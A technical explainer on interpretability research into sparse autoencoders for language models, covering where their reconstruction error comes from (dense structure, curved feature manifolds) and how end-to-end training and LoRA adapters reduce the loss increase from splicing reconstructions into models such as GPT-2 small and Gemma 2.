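Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each reduced the loss increase roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear error perhaps having a slightly larger effect. The nonlinear error therefore also contributes to the loss increase. Where the two parts are equally large, eliminating only the linear error would leave roughly half of the increase.

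### Where the error could come from

Engels and colleagues propose a model of activations in which only some of the structure is sparse:

**x** = Σ *wᵢ***y***ᵢ* + Dense(**x**)

The sum runs over sparse features with directions **y***ᵢ* and strengths *wᵢ*. Dense(**x**) is everything that doesn't fit into a small number of dimensions, such as noise or features that are not directions at all. An SAE with *m* latents learns the *m* most common features, but only approximately, with directions **ŷ***ᵢ* and strengths *ŵᵢ*. Its error is then the sum of these terms:

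- **Absent features**, Σ *wᵢ***y***ᵢ* over the features beyond the first *m*. This term shrinks as the SAE gets wider.
- **Dense structure**, Dense(**x**), which a sparse code can't represent at any width.
- **Introduced error**, Σ (*wᵢ***y***ᵢ* − *ŵᵢ***ŷ***ᵢ*) over the first *m* features. The SAE has learned these features but gets their strengths or directions slightly wrong, or activates a latent when the feature is absent.

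The hypothesis is that linear error consists mostly of absent features and dense structure, while nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. This would explain why wider SAEs, which have fewer absent features, have less predictable errors. It would also explain why nonlinear FVU stays constant as width changes, if the amount of introduced error depends little on width.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the regression can separate the terms by building artificial activations whose composition they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations because these are sparse sums of known directions. They then removed some of the SAE's latents to imitate absent features, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate dense structure, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense structure had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the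 estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other kind of noise.

The method failed in a second experiment, where the features were 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Without noise, the nonlinear error should have stayed constant as the number of missing features changed, but it rose and then fell. Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions lack some structure that SAE latents have. Whether the split works on a real model therefore depends on how the model's true features are arranged, which nobody knows.

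Linear error can include noise as well as missing features, because noise can be linearly predictable. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every sparse feature perfectly, and the activation also contains Gaussian noise in directions perpendicular to those features. The SAE's error is then exactly this noise, and a matrix that projects **x** onto those directions predicts it with an R² of 1, even though there is no sparse or interpretable feature left to find. In the artificial activations, too, noise in the input showed up mostly as linear error.

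A missing sparse feature can also show up as nonlinear error. Take two independent features of equal variance that point in opposite directions along the same line, as in the toy models of superposition, and suppose the SAE has learned only the first. Ignoring the rare inputs where both features are active, the activation along the line is *f*₁ − *f*₂ and the error is −*f*₂. Half of the activation's variance comes from *f*₁, so the best linear prediction of the error from the activation explains only half of the error's variance. The other half counts as nonlinear error, even though the whole error is one missing feature. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that when features overlap like this, the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error.

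SAEs trained on a narrow subject provide some evidence that linear error includes missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the analysis with SAEs trained on clinical text. These had a smaller error than the Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and less of it was linearly predictable. Clinical text presumably involves fewer features than general text, so the same number of latents can cover more of them. The drop in linear error would be hard to explain if that error consisted only of dense noise.

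### Trying to reduce the nonlinear error

If the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error, a better way of choosing latents might reduce it. An ordinary encoder chooses them all in one step. Inference-time optimisation keeps the decoder but replaces the encoder with a separate search for good latent values for each activation.

Engels and colleagues used a search method called gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time. At each step, it picks the decoder direction that best matches the remaining error, then adjusts the values of all the latents chosen so far. They let it use as many latents for each activation as the original SAE had used. The search lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. They suggest that the search corrects easy, linear errors such as shrinkage.

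The encoder's choices therefore seem to cause little of the nonlinear error. This isn't certain, because gradient pursuit is a greedy method and may miss the best combination of latents. The search also didn't test whether the decoder's directions are wrong, since it used the same ones.

In the other attempt, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it. Depending on the component, these reconstructions predicted 6% to 10% of the variance in the total error and 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error. This could help somewhat in tracing how information moves between layers, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

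The reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because the two would be correlated whatever caused the error. The reconstruction equals **x** minus the linear and nonlinear errors. The regression makes the nonlinear error uncorrelated with **x**, and so with the linear error. Subtracting the nonlinear error therefore makes the reconstruction negatively correlated with it.

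### Dense features

The evidence for dense structure has become stronger since 2024. SAEs usually have some latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these represented anything or were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, using the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, near the end of the model. They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in the new SAE.

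Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues propose that this happens because a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. This is simpler than the earlier guess by Gao and colleagues, who saw such pairs in GPT-2 small and thought they were a failure of training, with one latent cancelling spurious activity in the other.

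Some of these latents have identifiable roles. In early layers, many track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant to the next prediction. At layer 25, about a fifth of these latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Others influence how confident the model's prediction is, or respond to nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning.

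In the middle layers, some pairs of latents seem to track the current topic, so their meaning changes from one text to another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these pairs and asked another language model to judge which of the two latents the output resembled. It called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples of the latents' activity in the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A list of latents with one fixed meaning each would describe such directions poorly.

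Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their results show that the residual stream contains dense structure, but not how much of the SAE error it causes, because latents that the SAE has learned contribute to the reconstruction. Dense structure could still add to the error by using up the limited number of latents active on each token (L0). A pair of latents that represents one line is active on nearly every token, so it uses up to one active latent per token. If the residual stream had 100 such lines, an SAE with 60 active latents per token would have to leave out many of them, however wide it was. This would be consistent with an error floor that falls as L0 rises.

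A sparse code also captures variation poorly when the variation is spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case, in which an activation has one stable component plus Gaussian variation spread evenly over other directions. In an invented example, this variation has a typical length of 10 and covers 400 directions, so its standard deviation in each is 0.5. If the SAE has one latent per direction with a threshold of 1, the variation in any one direction is rarely large enough to pass the threshold, even though the total is large. Each latent is active only about 2% of the time, and the SAE loses about 87% of the variation's squared length.

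Engels and colleagues suggest adding a low-rank dense side channel to SAEs, a linear path that carries part of the activation around the sparse code through a few dimensions, but they did not build one. The bypass that Delisle and Tan tested is a one-dimensional side channel, and it made a large difference only in Qwen2.5 7B. They also found that, outside the dominant component, SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed activations better than 64 principal components did, even when the components could differ from token to token. A sparse code is therefore better than a purely low-rank one of the same size, but a wider side channel might still help, because these SAEs left a substantial error.

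### Curved features

Another possibility is that features are curves or surfaces, often called manifolds, instead of single directions. *The Geometric Wall* compares 844 Gemma Scope SAEs with the geometry of the activations they reconstruct. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate an error floor. Within each of the two Gemma models, the floor was higher at layers where activations were more curved and had more intrinsic dimensions (independent ways to move along the surface).

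Curvature and dimension are correlated in real models, so the same paper separates them using 150 artificial manifolds. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAE got wider, and curvature was the better predictor of the error at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. The proposed reason is that a sum of a few directions lies in a flat space, and a curved surface bends away from any such space.

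This supports a mismatch between SAEs and the shape of the activations as one source of error. But *The Geometric Wall* acknowledges that it doesn't show the error persists at infinite width. Curvature alone isn't enough to make it persist. If activations lie on a circle and one latent is active at a time, eight evenly spaced directions give an average squared error of about 5% of the squared length, and 80 directions give 0.05%. With two latents active at a time, four directions (up, down, left and right) reconstruct every point exactly. For error to persist at infinite width, something more would be needed, such as too many curved features active at once for the number of active latents allowed.

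Manifolds could also increase the error indirectly, by taking latents away from other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat SAE training as dividing *N* latents among features. They assume that the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*r*), and that giving a feature *n* latents reduces the loss on it to *n*^−*s*. If *s* is smaller than *r*, the SAE does best by covering the common manifolds ever more finely, and the number of features it learns grows only as *N*^((1+*s*)/(1+*r*)). With *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, ten times as many latents would yield only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned just 3 million features even though only the most common feature was a manifold.

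On this account, much of the dark matter would be sparse, perhaps interpretable features that have no latents left to represent them. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. In their toy experiments, SAEs used dozens of latents to cover a circle of fixed radius, but when the distance from the centre also varied, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features also vary in this way, manifolds would use up few latents.

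*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines curves that represent concepts such as years, temperatures and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these curves, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly, so the model uses these curves. Bhalla and colleagues then reconstructed each curve from a limited number of SAE latents, starting with the most useful. Accuracy kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the curve's number of dimensions. In most SAEs, some latents for the curve of years represented the final digit and others the decade. The SAEs had spread each curve over many partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution.

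Dilution is mainly a problem for interpreting the latents, since an SAE can spread a curve across many latents and still reconstruct it accurately. Bhalla and colleagues studied only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and the reconstructions preserved the curves. Dilution could still add to the error when the number of active latents is fixed, because each redundant latent used for a curve leaves one fewer for the rest of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much error this causes.

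## Training the autoencoder on the model's output

Some of an SAE's error may be unavoidable at a given sparsity, but training can change which parts of the activation the SAE gets wrong. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions instead of its activations. They call these end-to-end SAEs, and they use the term local SAEs for ordinary ones, which are trained only to reconstruct the activation at their own layer.

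Braun and colleagues object to local training because a latent can reduce the squared error a lot and still matter little to the model's predictions. Adding latents may not solve this, because wider SAEs tend to split features into ever narrower ones rather than finish learning a small, fixed set. For example, a wider SAE might replace a latent for the word "by" with separate latents for "led by", "killed by" and "posted by". Each split reduces the squared error slightly. Braun and colleagues therefore argue that local SAEs may spend much of their limited capacity on patterns in the data that the model hardly uses.

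### The three losses

Let **x** be the activation at the SAE's layer *l* in a model with *L* layers, **f** the latent values and **x̂** the reconstruction. At a later layer *k*, let **x***ₖ* be the activation in the intact model and **x̂***ₖ* the activation in the spliced model. KL stands for the divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. Braun and colleagues compare three losses:

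- Local: ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁
- End-to-end: KL + λ‖**f**‖₁
- End-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL + λ‖**f**‖₁ + (β/(*L* − *l*)) Σ ‖**x***ₖ* − **x̂***ₖ*‖²

All three losses include the same L1 sparsity penalty. The sum in the last loss runs over the layers after the SAE's layer, and β sets the weight of that sum.

A training step for a local SAE takes a batch of activations, reconstructs them, measures the squared error and adjusts the SAE's weights. It doesn't need the layers after **x**. A step of end-to-end training is a splice test followed by a correction:

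1. Splice in **x̂**, compute the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions and add the sparsity penalty.
2. Work backwards through the later layers to find how each coordinate of **x̂** affects this loss, and from there how each of the SAE's weights does.
3. Adjust the SAE's weights, leaving the language model's weights as they are.

With the downstream term, step 1 also compares the activations of the intact and spliced models at every later layer. It doesn't compare them at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE can drop anything in **x** that doesn't affect later layers.

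In the four-token model from earlier, the output is much more sensitive to the first coordinate of the activation than to the second. For an error of 0.2 in either coordinate, the squared error has a slope of 0.4, so local training corrects both equally. The KL divergence has a slope of 9.6 for the first coordinate and 0.2 for the second, so end-to-end training corrects the first about 50 times as strongly, without needing the sensitivity matrix F to be calculated.

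### Why the model stays frozen

An earlier method, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), also trained a sparse code on the model's output, but changed the model as well. It replaces each activation with the sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list. A code is either present at full strength or absent, so the method picks the codes closest in direction to the activation and adds them up. It fine-tunes the language model and the codes together on next-token prediction, with a squared-error term to keep the codes close to the activations.

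A 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.74 nats on Wikipedia text with a codebook added to every attention head, using eight codes at a time. The same model fine-tuned without codebooks had a loss of 2.41 nats. The codebook model's loss was about the same as that of a fine-tuned Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

This result depended on retraining the language model. The codebook model predicted 46% of next tokens correctly, but accuracy fell to 31% when Tamkin and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the codes, and to 28% when they trained the codes on squared error alone. They didn't tune these comparisons thoroughly, but the gap is large.

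The drawback is that the codes then describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original. Braun and colleagues froze the model to avoid this. Their task was also much easier, because they replaced activations at one layer instead of in every attention head, and their latents could take any positive value.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with about 46,000 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at the inputs to layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero). They used 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and a range of sparsity penalties. For SAEs with similar L0 (in brackets), the table shows the increase in loss, in nats, when their reconstructions replace the model's activations.

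| Layer | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

They interpolated between SAEs of different sparsity at layer 6 and found that, for any L0 between 50 and 300, splicing in either kind of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45% of the loss increase caused by a local SAE with the same L0. The advantage looks smaller at layer 10, where the end-to-end SAE in the table causes 65% of the local SAE's loss increase, although it also uses fewer latents.

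The reduction in active latents is just as large. At layer 6, a local SAE needed 69 active latents per token to bring the loss increase from splicing in its reconstructions down to about 0.145 nats. An end-to-end SAE needed 28, and one with the downstream term reached 0.124 nats with 37. Over the whole dataset, the local SAE used 26,000 different latents, the end-to-end SAE used 22,000, and the one with the downstream term used 15,000. These totals are less reliable, because raising the learning rate reduced them for every kind of SAE.

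More training would probably not have closed the gap, since giving the local SAEs 77,000 latents or twice as much text made no noticeable difference to the trade-off between L0 and the loss increase from splicing in their reconstructions. But a better design might have narrowed it. The local SAEs used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and their reconstructions at layer 6 were about 8% too short. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage and degrade the model less at the same squared error.

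Results on a larger model also suggest that the size of end-to-end training's advantage depends on the comparison. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The end-to-end loss combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer. With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did as well or slightly better. Karvonen suggests that squared error is easier to optimise and is good enough when many latents are active. In GPT-2 small, however, the end-to-end advantage persisted up to an average of 300 active latents.

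End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. At layer 2, it took 12 hours 24 minutes on one GPU, compared with 3 hours 45 minutes for local training. At layer 10, it took 10 hours 12 minutes, compared with 5 hours 19 minutes. The ratio is lower near the end of the model because end-to-end training backpropagates through fewer layers and local training has to run more of the model to obtain the activations. Adding the downstream term took less than ten extra minutes because end-to-end training already computes the activations that the term compares.

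The extra compute can be much greater in other settings, because local training can shuffle stored activations and reuse them for several SAEs, which end-to-end training can't do. Karvonen found that a short fine-tune at the end of local training gives a similar benefit with much less compute.

Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, tried another way to avoid running the later layers at every step. They estimated once, from 1,000 prompts, how a change to the activation affects the final residual stream on average. They kept only the 1,536 most influential of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions and trained an SAE on those with squared error. In tests of how well the latents identify concepts, this helped slightly when very few latents were allowed but did not help otherwise. Averaging over contexts may be one reason the gain was small.

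### What local SAEs spend latents on

The smaller loss increase from end-to-end SAEs at the same L0 implies that local SAEs leave out something the model uses. To see what local SAEs represent instead, Braun and colleagues mapped their latents together with those of end-to-end SAEs trained with the downstream term, and looked at regions where one kind of latent was more common.

At layer 6, the local SAE had many more latents than the end-to-end SAE for late positions in a passage (91 versus 18 in one region) and for places where a word such as "Moreover" or "Finally" might come next (67 versus 3). In a region for the words "by" and "from", the local SAE's latents responded to narrow phrases, while the end-to-end SAE's responded to the words in a broad range of contexts. But the end-to-end SAE was finer in a region mostly for the marker between documents, with 48 latents to the local SAE's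 2.

The clearest example of wasted capacity comes from layer 10. In a region where latents point away from the first principal component, the local SAE had 593 latents and the end-to-end SAE had only 2. This component is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations at the first position. To test whether its value matters at later positions, Braun and colleagues replaced it at all of them with values from other text. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The local SAE still reproduced the component faithfully. The end-to-end SAE did so at the first position, where the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was 0.996, but the correlation was only 0.26 at later positions.

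This is a direct example of an SAE learning something that reduces squared error but hardly affects the output. It can't fully explain the gap in how much splicing raises the loss, because 593 latents are less than 2% of those in use in the local SAE. They may make up a larger share of the active latents on some tokens, as Delisle and Tan found for the dominant component in other SAEs.

Transcoders, the sparse networks that imitate an MLP layer, seem to have the same problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and applied a linear map trained on both squared error and KL divergence. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, even though the neurons explained much less of the variance in the layers' outputs. Adding terms to the reconstruction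 recovered some of the missing variance but didn't improve the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from training the map on KL divergence, which is also the measure on which they did better.

### Reaching the same output by a different route

The main danger of end-to-end training is that the spliced model may produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream represents that the text is French, and another raises the probability of French words. At the SAE's layer, the activation is (3, 0). The next layer adds twice the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 6), and the output depends only on the second coordinate.

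An SAE that returns (0, 6) gives the same output, because the next layer reads zero and adds nothing, but the second coordinate is already 6. The KL divergence is zero, so training on it does not correct the reconstruction. Someone studying the latents would then conclude that the model had already selected French words at this layer, when it had only detected the language.

Braun and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing activations after the splice, using the three layer 6 SAEs that increased the loss by similar amounts. At every later layer, the activations had a much higher squared error with the purely end-to-end SAE than with the local SAE, even though the local SAE preserved the predictions no better. The same was true of the SAEs at layers 2 and 10.

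Part of the error is a change of scale. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it becomes each GPT-2 layer's input, so shrinking the whole stream barely changes that input. Excluding the first position, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations at layer 6, and 15% at layer 10. Later layers still add their outputs to the stream at full size, so after the layer 6 reconstruction, those outputs are about three times as large relative to the stream as they were originally.

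The L1 penalty may encourage this, because halving every latent value halves the penalty while changing the predictions relatively little. TopK doesn't create this incentive. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses TopK for end-to-end SAEs, which also makes them easy to compare with local SAEs at the same L0. The two kinds of SAE differ in more than scale, however. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance than before, but still less than the local ones.

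Local SAEs trained from different random seeds learned similar directions, but purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, even though their L0 and the loss increase from splicing in their reconstructions hardly varied. Many different dictionaries must therefore preserve the model's predictions about equally well. This makes sense if the later layers are insensitive to many directions, because the loss then barely constrains the decoder's output along them.

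Neither result proves that the spliced model uses a different mechanism. Errors in directions that don't affect the model's output would also increase the squared error at later layers, and could make the decoders of two equally faithful SAEs differ. Squared-error training doesn't guarantee stable latents either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found that 9,800 of 32,000 latents had a close match in another run. With a million latents, only 22,000 did. Whatever its cause, instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants a list of the features the model uses.

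Adding the downstream term removed much of the problem. The squared error at later layers was almost the same as the local SAE's, while the SAE at layer 6 used about half as many latents per token. The latents were similar across seeds, and more similar to those of the local SAE, apart from a group that pointed in very different directions. Karvonen adds squared error at the SAE's own layer for the same reason, since different activations can produce the same output and KL divergence alone does not distinguish between them.

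The downstream term compares activations only after the next layer has acted, so it can miss a change that the next layer uses and then erases. In the French example, the two models reach (3, 6) and (0, 6), a squared error of 9, so the term would penalize the change. If the next layer also erased the first coordinate after using it, both models would reach (0, 6), and the term would be zero. The reconstructions also remained poor at the SAE's own layer even with the term, averaging 56% of the original length at layer 6 and 32% at layer 10.

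The other limitation is that squared error at later layers also gives weight to variation that the model never uses, so the SAE may again devote latents to it, as Braun and colleagues acknowledge. They also had to use a much smaller β at layer 10 than at the other two layers, and they did little to optimise the loss.

### Interpretability and influence of the latents

An SAE could preserve the model's predictions with latents that nobody can interpret. To test this, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE, based on the five examples where each latent was most active. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used each description to predict the latent's activity on other text where it was strongly active.

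At similar L0, the average score of the end-to-end SAEs with the downstream term differed from the local SAEs' by −0.01 to 0.03, depending on the layer, and no difference was significant. When splicing in either type increased the loss by a similar amount, the end-to-end SAEs were sparser and scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference in score at layer 10. This advantage disappears at similar L0, so it probably comes from the sparsity that end-to-end training allows rather than from a better choice of directions. The test used only text where the latents were strongly active, and it didn't include the purely end-to-end SAEs, whose latents seem the most likely to be arbitrary.

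In an experiment by Lee and Heimersheim, end-to-end latents did not influence the output more than local ones, even though their training depends on it. The experiment perturbed activations at layer 6 of GPT-2 small along decoder directions from local SAEs, purely end-to-end SAEs, and end-to-end SAEs with the downstream term. At an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end latents had the least effect. Latents from the SAE with the downstream term also had less effect than local ones when the added vectors were short, though the difference shrank as the vectors got longer.

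Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this is because end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions. Braun and colleagues had found that the most similar pairs of latents in end-to-end SAEs are less alike than those in local SAEs. Like isotropic noise, more evenly spread latents should have less effect on average.

The comparison may not be fair at equal L0, as Lee and Heimersheim point out. Latents from sparser SAEs have larger effects, and an end-to-end SAE can be sparser for the same increase in loss when spliced into the model. The test also adds each direction to an activation of normal length, but end-to-end SAEs learn their directions for much shorter reconstructions, where a vector of the same length would make a larger relative difference. The result is therefore weak evidence that end-to-end latents matter less when the SAE is in use, but it contradicts the simple expectation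 that they would have more influence.

In the same experiments, the errors of end-to-end SAEs had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which their effect grew rapidly, while the errors of local SAEs behaved much like covariance-matched random vectors. End-to-end training can therefore move a sparse code's errors into directions to which the model is much less sensitive, but this lower sensitivity holds only within a certain distance of the original activation.

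### When the test becomes the target

Splice cost was a popular measure of SAE quality before end-to-end training, which trains SAEs almost directly to lower it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it, so splice cost may be a poor measure of SAEs trained this way. Braun and colleagues consider this objection and reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance. On this view, optimising for KL divergence and downstream reconstruction is optimising for what researchers want.

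The reply is a good reason to care about the loss increase from splicing, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A local SAE isn't trained to preserve the model's predictions, so a small loss increase is some evidence that it has found structure the model uses. For an end-to-end SAE, a small increase mainly shows that its training worked and generalizes to new text. The purely end-to-end SAEs had small loss increases but unstable latents and large errors at later layers, and only measures outside their training loss revealed these problems. Once the training loss also includes downstream error, evidence about the latents has to come from other tests, such as whether they recur across seeds or whether changing them has the expected effect on the model.

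The choice of target also affects the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) replace each token's activation at the layer that most influences the prediction of the next token. They report that with 64 active latents, this lowered the loss of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by 0.20 nats relative to the original activations, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

The method chooses the layer using the token that actually comes next, which the model doesn't have access to. Zeng and colleagues argue that the activation depends only on earlier text, and that the SAE improves the loss by removing parts of the activation irrelevant to the prediction. Even if they are right, such a reconstruction would score better than a perfect one on loss alone. KL divergence is a safer target because it also penalises changes that improve the loss.

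### Larger models

End-to-end training has remained uncommon since 2024, which Karvonen attributes to the amount of compute it requires. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a further weakness when they tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model much larger than GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs with squared error and with KL divergence on the same data from the model, using 18 million to 144 million tokens. They focused on how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, and how well the best single latent identified an attribute of the user, such as marital status, rather than on the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions.

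The SAEs trained on KL divergence stopped improving at around 72 million tokens, and with more data their latents became worse at identifying user attributes. They also gained less than ordinary SAEs when the number of active latents rose from 16 to 50. Huang and colleagues suggest that KL divergence can capture the relevant information with few latents but may be too easy to optimise, leaving little for the SAE to learn from. Another possible explanation is that a user's marital status rarely affects the next few tokens, so training on those predictions would do little to make an SAE represent it. An end-to-end SAE captures only what affects the predictions it is trained on, which may leave out things a researcher would want to know.

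This kind of training has been used on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied how training a model to reason changes its MLP layers. They replaced a reasoning model's MLP layers with those of the model it was built from, and added a small transcoder beside each one to supply the difference. They trained the transcoders so that the modified model would match the original reasoning model's predictions and its activations at every layer.

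With a transcoder at every layer, the alternative-route problem takes another form, because later transcoders could learn to undo the errors of earlier ones. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues added "bridging" losses, which involve both the original model and the transcoder version. An activation from a randomly chosen layer of one is run through the remaining layers of the other, and the loss penalises any change in the predictions. Each transcoder then has to work with the original model's layers as well as with the other transcoders.

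They tested this by replacing only the first few layers, the last few or a single one. The predictions always stayed closer to the original model's than with every layer replaced, which suggests that the transcoders don't depend on each other to cancel errors. Without the bridging losses, the squared error of the activations stayed very low, but these partial replacements changed the predictions more, especially when they involved the last layers. A low squared error was therefore not enough to make the layers interchangeable, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a downstream reconstruction term alone.

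Without the transcoders, the 7-billion-parameter model's most probable token differed from that of the reasoning model 28.5% of the time. With them, this fell to 13.6% at an L0 of 0.1 and to 9.2% at an L0 of 10. Fine-tuning the MLP layers directly gave 8.5%, so little of the remaining gap is due to sparsity. The 32-billion-parameter version came close to the original reasoning model's accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, which required it to write thousands of tokens coherently. Matching the outputs and adding the bridging losses roughly tripled the compute needed for training.

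This shows that training on the output is feasible at that size, but the task was much easier than an SAE's. The original MLP layers still computed most of the MLP output, so the transcoders had to learn only what reasoning training had changed. An end-to-end SAE on the residual stream has to pass everything the later layers need through its active latents.

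## Repairing a trained autoencoder with a short fine-tune

Two methods get much of the benefit of end-to-end training with far less compute. Both start from an SAE already trained on squared error. One adapts the language model to the SAE, and the other trains the SAE a little longer on the model's output.

### Why end-to-end training takes so much compute

Training a local SAE takes one forward pass of the language model per batch of text, to produce the activations. End-to-end training needs a forward pass for the intact model's predictions, another for the spliced model's, and a backward pass to find how the reconstruction affects the KL divergence. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so end-to-end training uses about four times as much language model compute per batch as local training.

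Karvonen points out two more ways that local training saves compute compared with end-to-end training. It can stop the forward pass at the SAE's layer, which halves the language-model compute for an SAE in the middle of the model, and it can train several SAEs on the same activations. For six SAEs at the middle layer, end-to-end training can therefore need 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much language-model compute. The difference in total training time is smaller because the SAEs themselves take the same compute either way.

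End-to-end training also can't shuffle activations. The KL divergence depends on every earlier token in a passage, so passages have to stay whole, and each batch contains many related activations. A local SAE can train on batches that mix activations from single tokens in thousands of texts, which tends to produce better SAEs.

Using the model's output only in the last part of training avoids most of the extra compute. In the six-SAE example, using it for the last 5% of tokens would take 0.95 + 0.05 × 48 = 3.35 times the language-model compute of local training, instead of 48 times.

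### Adapting the model to the autoencoder

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) keep the SAE fixed and adapt the language model to it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + AB. A has *r* columns and B has *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. A 2,304 × 2,304 matrix has 5.3 million weights, but at rank 64, A and B together have only 295,000.

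Each training step replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, measures the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, and updates only the adapter matrices A and B. The adapters can go in every layer if the SAE is a TopK SAE, but they have to go in layers after a JumpReLU SAE, because earlier adapters could reduce the divergence by making more latents active.

Chen and colleagues applied this to Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Training on 15 million tokens reduced the loss increase from splicing in the SAE by 30% to 55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17 nats. The percentage reduction was largest for larger models, narrower SAEs and SAEs with fewer active latents, possibly because the initial loss increase was larger in those cases. The adapters were still improving when training stopped.

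They also trained their own SAEs, with 64 active latents, to compare training times. The table shows how many hours each method took to reach a given loss with the SAE spliced in.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Local SAE | Local SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.60 | 59 | 12 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.57 | not reached | 12 | 243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.73 | not reached | 9 | 96 |
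| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | not reached | 70 | 156 |

Adapting the model was 3 to 20 times as fast as training an SAE end to end on Gemma, and 2 to 10 times as fast on Llama. On Llama, however, the end-to-end SAE reached a loss of 2.67 nats, while the adapted model got no lower than 2.70. The end-to-end SAEs may still have been improving after more than a week of training, and Chen and colleagues did not tune the SAEs' learning rate, so the reported speed-ups could be somewhat too high.

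The adapters help more when several SAEs are in the model at once, since each SAE after the first receives activations already distorted by the ones before it. Splicing three SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B gave a loss of 3.55 nats, which adapters reduced to 2.45. With seven SAEs, adapters reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

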